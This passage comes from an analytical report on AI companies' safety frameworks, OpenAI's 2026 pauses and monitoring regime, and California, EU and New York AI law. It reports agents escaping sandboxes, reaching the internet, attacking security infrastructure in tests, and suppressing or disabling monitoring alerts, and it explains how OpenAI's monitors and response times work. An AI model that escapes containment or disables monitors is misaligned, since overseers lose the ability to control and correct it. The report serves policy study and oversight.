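| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs on research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly"; other work resumed case by case |
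| Activities involving Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | Astra activities that met them |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; OpenAI did not give the dates | Smaller-scale work afterwards, under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
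| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Not stated |

On the strictest reading, OpenAI broke the Critical rule. A model reaches a capability level when it has the capability, whatever the company has announced. If Astra was Critical on 1 September, it was presumably at or near that level in early August, and OpenAI continued some of Astra's training throughout August.

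OpenAI could reply that a halt can only begin once it knows that a model is Critical. By the time it designated Astra, it had set new requirements and applied them to the large run, so nothing was left to halt. This reading is reasonable, since the rule is meant to get safeguards in place before work continues. But OpenAI controls the date of the designation, and if it can always write the requirements first, the halt may never take effect.

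OpenAI had earlier taken a stricter approach, treating a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. In August it took this approach to Astra's security, applying its strictest requirements because the model *might* be Critical, but it did not do the same for the halt.

It is also hard to tell how much of the August pause resulted from the Critical rule. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, though, it said that after the break-in it had paused for two weeks to strengthen its training infrastructure. The rule and the break-in probably both played a part. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop work after an alarming incident, but weaker evidence that it will do so because a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework.

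The events of August are also relevant to whether a halt would cover internal use. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that failed the new security requirements, so its staff could keep using the model in ways that met them. A partial pause makes sense for a model that is dangerous because it might break out, since better containment reduces that danger. It would make less sense for a model that is Critical in self-improvement, because even a well-contained model could speed up research so much that people lost track of it, and only limits on the model's use for research would prevent that.

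### Whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard first

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new requirements for research with frontier models. It never published a document called a Critical standard, and this announcement is the nearest thing to one. Anything that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also designed the network so that a break-in at one point should not be enough to reach the internet, and it removed shared services that attackers might exploit. The strictest controls apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.

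These requirements came ten days before the large run restarted, so OpenAI can fairly say that it specified some requirements first. The 1 September announcement added that Critical safeguards must cover both malicious users and a misaligned model that acts without permission. It said that the danger from a misaligned model applies to internal development as well as to release.

This standard still lacks detail. OpenAI wants "a very high standard for alignment" and safeguards that "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions, but it doesn't say how it would recognise either. It may have more precise requirements internally, but outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed a demanding test or one written so that it could pass.

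Some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment is impressive. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried it. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not give in the announcement. A model that attempts an attack 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in 100 tests. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

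OpenAI did not update the framework before a model reached Critical, although it had said in section 4.4 of version 2 that it expected to. The timing matters because if OpenAI had written the standard in 2025, it would not have known which model had to meet it. In August 2026 it knew that the model was Astra and that every week of delay was expensive. OpenAI said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

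### The new monitoring duty

The most specific August requirement concerns monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of events.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour after detection. This response would be slow compared with how quickly an agent can act, but much faster than in July, when the agents operated for days.

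OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Because the requirement depends on capability and tool use, it covers evaluations like the one in July. It would also cover a model that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking, which the misalignment clause in version 2 does not clearly cover.

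The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running models, as opposed to updating them) that OpenAI monitors, or about a sixth of the two combined. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, particularly since training also includes a lot of computing that isn't inference. The monitoring still uses a lot of computing power for a company that is short of it, and version 2 would not obviously stop OpenAI from reducing the monitoring later.

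### A second escape in September

The new system had its first serious public test on 20 September, when an agent training on an information-search task found a gap in its environment's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours.

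OpenAI had improved at detecting trouble but was less quick to act on it. Under the August procedure, staff should pause the work if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, although this alert may not have been top priority. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, found the cause, and blocked the route in two independent layers.

This stop was broader than the one in August, although the incident was far less serious than the July break-in and no model had crossed a new threshold. The decision reflects well on OpenAI's judgement, and suggests that incidents influence its decisions at least as much as capability levels do.

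OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't include an off switch in their own programs. A run now also stops automatically when a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, because the Control Room's speed doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to give the order.

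In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described research environments without internet access, which the company had tested by having its strongest models try to break out.

### Internal deployment in November 2026

OpenAI gave its fullest account of internal use on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment.

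During research, the model works inside a sandbox, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet have enough trust in the model's alignment. Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model outside the sandbox, for example in a staff version of ChatGPT. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its AI.

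Several precautions apply at this stage:

- Before the model leaves the sandbox, staff test its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real work by the company's coding agent, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave.
- Filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons have the same settings as in the public version.
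- Employees who use Codex must normally use "Auto-Review", which checks potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user.
- OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do, with particular attention to models that take data out of the company or send confidential information to unauthorised recipients.

These precautions go well beyond version 2's clause on internal deployment because they apply even without a High rating in cybersecurity or large-scale use. A research model with limited hacking ability would also get alignment tests and monitoring. The filters also address the long-standing concern that companies protect their customers from a model better than they protect themselves.

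The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Version 2 is stricter about the group's involvement, since the group receives a report on every covered model.

None of the listed precautions is specific to AI research. An agent that edits training code gets the same treatment as one that answers questions about company policy, unless the monitors notice something. Some automated research may not count as internal deployment, because employees also use models during the research stage, sometimes on a larger scale than any customer does. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If a similar team of agents ran training experiments inside the sandbox, it would be contained and monitored, but it might never have to pass the alignment tests for leaving the sandbox. The agents' code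 and ideas would still leave the sandbox whenever a researcher used them in the next model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at the company, starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the model's unedited reasoning and the company's safety case documentation. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but its agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, for which the public has no other source of information.

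### The rewriting of the framework

When OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, press reports said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the company's models. That slightly understates how much version 2 changed in 2025, but its Critical rule was still a placeholder when OpenAI needed it. eWeek suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next version made the emergency safeguards permanent requirements.

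By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published that version. The November account describes how the company handles internal deployment but does not replace the framework's rules. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, includes monitoring of internal deployments among the company's methods, but it is not a new framework either.

Version 2 therefore remains OpenAI's own rule for internal use, although the company now does more than the rule requires. A new version would need to specify whether an evaluation with a thousand agents counts as internal deployment, and whether researchers must also stop using a model when OpenAI halts its development.

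## How far the wording binds the companies

Both companies have a few firm duties on internal use, but those duties depend on standards that each company sets for itself, and each judges whether it has met them. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This probably makes Google DeepMind's rule on internal use legally binding. OpenAI has designated a different document for legal purposes, so the Preparedness Framework may bind it only indirectly.

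### Firm verbs and undefined standards

| Wording | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm duties | High-risk internal deployments happen "only after" approval; a safety case is part of that approval at a CCL; staff "will carry out" periodic assessments at the TCL | "Require" security controls at High; "require" misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity; "halt further development" at Critical |
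| Discretion | Safeguards "may include" monitoring and auditing; the assessment "could take into account" a model's propensities; documents "may be updated" after incidents | A misalignment report for autonomous models is a "potential response"; the SAG "may opt" for outside opinions; the board may reverse a decision "where necessary" |
| Undefined standards | "Acceptable level"; "severe threat scenarios"; "appropriate governance function" | "Sufficiently minimize"; "large-scale"; "significant agents"; "a Critical standard" |

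The firm verbs mostly apply to procedure. An auditor with access to Google's records could compare the date of an approval with the date when researchers first used the model, and deployment before approval would clearly break the rule. The auditor would find it much harder to check whether a risk was at an "acceptable level", because the text allows a reviewer to accept a 1% chance of severe harm or to insist on no more than one in a million.

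OpenAI's "halt" is the strongest verb in either framework because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the remaining risk. But OpenAI decides when a model counts as Critical and what a Critical standard contains, as it did with Astra.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, a paper from September 2025, separates what OpenAI's framework demands from what it requests, encourages or allows. It finds that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It also criticises the framework for letting the chief executive approve dangerous deployments alone while only requesting oversight by the board committee. The paper concludes that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and guarantees no mitigation.

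That conclusion seems too strong as a reading of the text, since "require" and "halt" are demands. The paper's criticism that OpenAI encourages the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities also fits version 2 poorly, because OpenAI abolished the Medium level in that version and the paper's example is the o1 model from 2024. The remark about the PDF file is harder to answer, because a company's demand on itself guarantees little if nobody else can enforce it, and California's law was not yet in force when the paper appeared.

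### Exceptions and amendments

Google DeepMind's widest exception concerns security. A model at an ML R&D CCL needs the recommended level of protection for its weights, "or we otherwise assess" that its protection is adequate. Google DeepMind gives two examples of grounds for such an assessment:

- The protection matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities or risks have.
- The benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

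Google could accept level 2 security on RAND's scale for an automated AI researcher if its competitors used only level 2 for theirs, although it recommends level 4. It argues that high security has little value for society unless the whole industry adopts it. This makes some sense for theft, because a thief can take the worst-guarded model. But Google also relies on security to stop its own model from copying itself out of the company, and such an escape is no less dangerous when a competitor's security is weak.

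The exception doesn't extend to the approval Google requires before high-risk internal use. That approval is flexible because reviewers follow a principle of proportionality, weighing safeguards against the expected impact of the risk and the harm to innovation. Google also doesn't commit to particular safeguards until a model reaches a level, so nobody can hold it to one, such as monitoring, before then.

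OpenAI's main exception is its marginal-risk clause. Another developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
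- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The second condition is the most useful to outsiders, because they can see whether OpenAI has met it. The third is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards, since nearly any safeguards would be more protective.

The clause makes more sense for misuse than for internal research. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a competitor's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But if a competitor lets an unmonitored agent edit its training code, an agent at OpenAI could still sabotage OpenAI's code just as easily as before, and two companies taking this risk are more dangerous than one. The first condition should therefore stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards, provided it judges the risk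 honestly. OpenAI would also struggle to confirm how a competitor uses a model it hasn't released.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account less conspicuously. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about other companies' safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to this judgment. A higher baseline makes the same deployment look less harmful. OpenAI could say that this affects only how the SAG measures the risk, not the standard it holds safeguards to, but the two are hard to separate in practice.

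Both companies can also change the rules. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version. OpenAI also promises a yearly review, and its leadership decides on any changes to the Preparedness Framework. Neither framework requires notice before a change takes effect, so either company could relax a rule just before it would have applied.

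### Why the companies want flexibility

The companies defend this flexibility by saying that the science is immature and the threats keep changing. Google writes that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that risk assessment is still developing. OpenAI cites a "highly dynamic development landscape" and lessons from earlier deployments.

They have a point. Google replaced the four Deployment Levels of its first framework after nine months. If those levels had been binding, staff might have spent time meeting a standard the company already considered inferior.

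But immature science explains vague technical standards much better than it explains vague procedures. Google doesn't need a better test for deception to say who approves a deployment. Many of the details that *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found missing are procedural. OpenAI could likewise define "large-scale" by a number of users or agents and revise the number each year.

Uncertainty can also justify stricter wording. Google's TCL applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could undermine human control, so poor evidence leads to more caution. Either company could likewise refuse a deployment whenever reviewers couldn't estimate the remaining risk well enough to decide whether to accept it.

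### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law on frontier AI developers. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted in September 2025, it contains several provisions on internal use:

- The developer's published framework must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
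- The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk.

The developer must comply with its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement limits the developer's power to amend the framework, but it applies only after the change is made.

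SB 53 requires developers to describe an approach but lets them choose it. A company that honestly described weak safeguards and then applied them would comply. The founder of the Midas Project summarised the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", with a duty to be honest about the plan and not to violate it.

The law also covers fewer dangers than the two companies' rules on AI research. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that sped up research beyond what people could oversee would fall outside this definition until the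 speed-up threatened to cause such an incident.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Without injury, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that broke out of its sandbox but hurt nobody.

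Each violation of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. He will need them to enforce the rules on internal use, because the summaries that developers send to the state are exempt from its public records law, so outsiders cannot get them through records requests. Employees who assess or manage the risks of internal use may be the best source of evidence, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report a violation.

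OpenAI now considers SB 53 too narrow. In August 2026, it asked California to add monitoring during training and evaluation to the law, along with stronger cybersecurity rules, according to Goryachev (2026) in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53, the AI Safety Law*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. It made the request a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

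### Europe and New York

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of developers than SB 53 does. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Google's own approval rule, by contrast, exempts development. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model they put on the market, so a regulator sees the company's reasoning as well as its policy.

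Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable allowed the AI Office to enforce these rules from August 2026.

How far this covers internal use depends on the Act. One of its recitals exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service" and don't affect people's rights. A model that drafts internal memos would probably qualify. An agent that writes most of the code for the company's next commercial model would be hard to exempt, though the company might argue that the next model is the product and the agent only a tool. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but aren't binding on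 their own, so the question remains open.

As of early December 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. It will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than SB 53's 15 days, and create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For internal use, the faster reports would probably matter most, since agents that escape can do a lot of damage in 15 days.

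### Which framework the law enforces

OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's "own approach".

The Frontier Governance Framework does not require OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level or to have misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It covers models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models deployed internally, with respect to risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

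That last phrase comes from SB 53, but OpenAI uses it more narrowly. The law covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's wording covers only the risk of circumvention. It leaves out, for example, the risk that an employee uses an internal model to develop a biological weapon, which is a catastrophic risk from internal use but doesn't involve a model circumventing oversight. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards against biological misuse wouldn't cover this case either, because OpenAI requires them only before external deployment.

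"In some cases" is also hard to reconcile with a duty that applies to all of a developer's frontier models. OpenAI might mean that only some internal models are capable enough to pose such a risk, but it could have said so and explained how it decides which ones.

Could California enforce the Preparedness Framework anyway? There are at least three ways it might try:

- The state could argue that the designated framework incorporates it. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployments. This argument is strongest for the approval process and weakest for the halt, which the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention.
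- SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. A promise to halt could be misleading if OpenAI had no intention of keeping it. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- General consumer law also forbids deceptive business practices. California chose this approach in November 2026.

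All of these are less direct than the duty to comply with a designated framework. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation, so the company may well treat it as binding in practice, though a court might not.

The review of version 3.1 notes that Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't appear to have published a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomes this. Google doesn't state in version 3.1 which laws the framework is meant to satisfy. If it is Google's framework under SB 53, Google is legally required to get approval before high-risk internal deployments, at least where the approval rule addresses catastrophic risk. OpenAI's rule for a model that automates research is more drastic than Google's, but Google's is probably easier to enforce.

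Google may also have had to explain its switch from "large scale" to "high-risk" deployments in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect. If the change was material, Google had to publish a justification within 30 days, and the change log doesn't mention it. Google would have difficulty arguing that it had only clarified which deployments were dangerous, because some company-wide uses that needed approval under the old wording probably no longer do.

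### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned internal deployment. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework, and the group treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

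In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but insisted that the rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

The dispute arises from a difference between two neighbouring columns of the cybersecurity entry. OpenAI warns in the risk column that models might get past its sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the safeguards column, it requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment without mentioning that condition.

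OpenAI's reading has some support, because the safeguards are supposed to be specific to the risk and the only misalignment risk in that entry involves an autonomous model. A model that can't act alone for long can hardly escape and hide from its monitors.

The text better supports the critics. OpenAI attached conditions to other safeguards in the same column, such as "for external deployment", and could have added one here. The text also has a separate entry for models with long-range autonomy, which requires a misalignment report if the model is High in any category. That entry would largely repeat the cybersecurity entry's requirement if OpenAI's reading were right. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed them.

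Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

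OpenAI was more cautious about the model's hacking ability than about its autonomy. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity but treated it as High anyway. For autonomy, it took a lack of definitive evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Since it was unsure about both, OpenAI could have treated the model as High in both, which would have required some extra monitoring of its own staff's use.

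The complaint also has a weakness, because the clause applies to large-scale *internal* deployment, and releasing the model to customers wouldn't by itself violate it. To show a violation, the Midas Project would need to know how many OpenAI employees were using the model and under what protections, and only OpenAI could tell it that. The attorney general could demand this information, but his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed by December.

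The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, which seems the best lesson from the case. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and the reason. A clarification in a model's safety report has much the same effect as an amendment, but the developer publishes it alongside the model whose compliance it is defending.

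### California's lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. The California Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI and was also monitoring more broadly whether the AI industry complied with California law. On 16 November, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

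The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes two older laws in its caption, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. SB 53 isn't there. The state alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment they could escape from
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped
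- misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight
- obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages

In its introduction, the state also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", but it doesn't name the Preparedness Framework there. The main accusations would stand without this one, because a company can create a public nuisance whatever its policies are.

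The older laws probably suit this case better. The break-in caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the state would have had to argue about whether the incident met SB 53's definitions and which of OpenAI's documents applied. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. "Unlawful" can include violating another statute, so the state could still use SB 53 to support its claim. "Fraudulent" covers statements likely to deceive the public, which could include promises in a safety framework.

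If courts accept that approach, firm wording will carry more legal risk than hedged wording. A company can hardly mislead anyone by writing that safeguards "may include" monitoring, but a claim that it monitors its tests constantly is much easier to disprove, particularly when no monitor was running on the model that escaped. Lawyers might then advise companies to replace their remaining firm duties with "may" and "as appropriate". SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because developers can only be in breach of commitments they have made.

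Some of the evidence concerns ordinary internal use. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's early-October admission that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. This may be more worrying for internal research than the July attack, because OpenAI's safeguards for staff use rely heavily on monitoring and these agents were already past the stage at which the company keeps models in a sandbox.

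The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The difference shows how little outsiders learn about a company's internal models without a subpoena, but it doesn't prove a violation of SB 53, because many of the incidents may have been too minor to require reporting.

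OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every person who saw a misleading statement, the total could be very large. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

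The court order the state is seeking could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its test environments, and OpenAI's leadership couldn't amend the order or find an exception in it. The order could also cover evaluations, which neither company's rule on internal deployment clearly covers.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Google and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including these two, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31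 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. At first, an auditor may have little to compare a company's conduct with except the company's own framework. The auditor could still use it to check firm duties, such as Google's duty to approve each high-risk internal deployment before it begins. To judge whether a risk is "acceptable", the auditor would need a standard from outside the framework.
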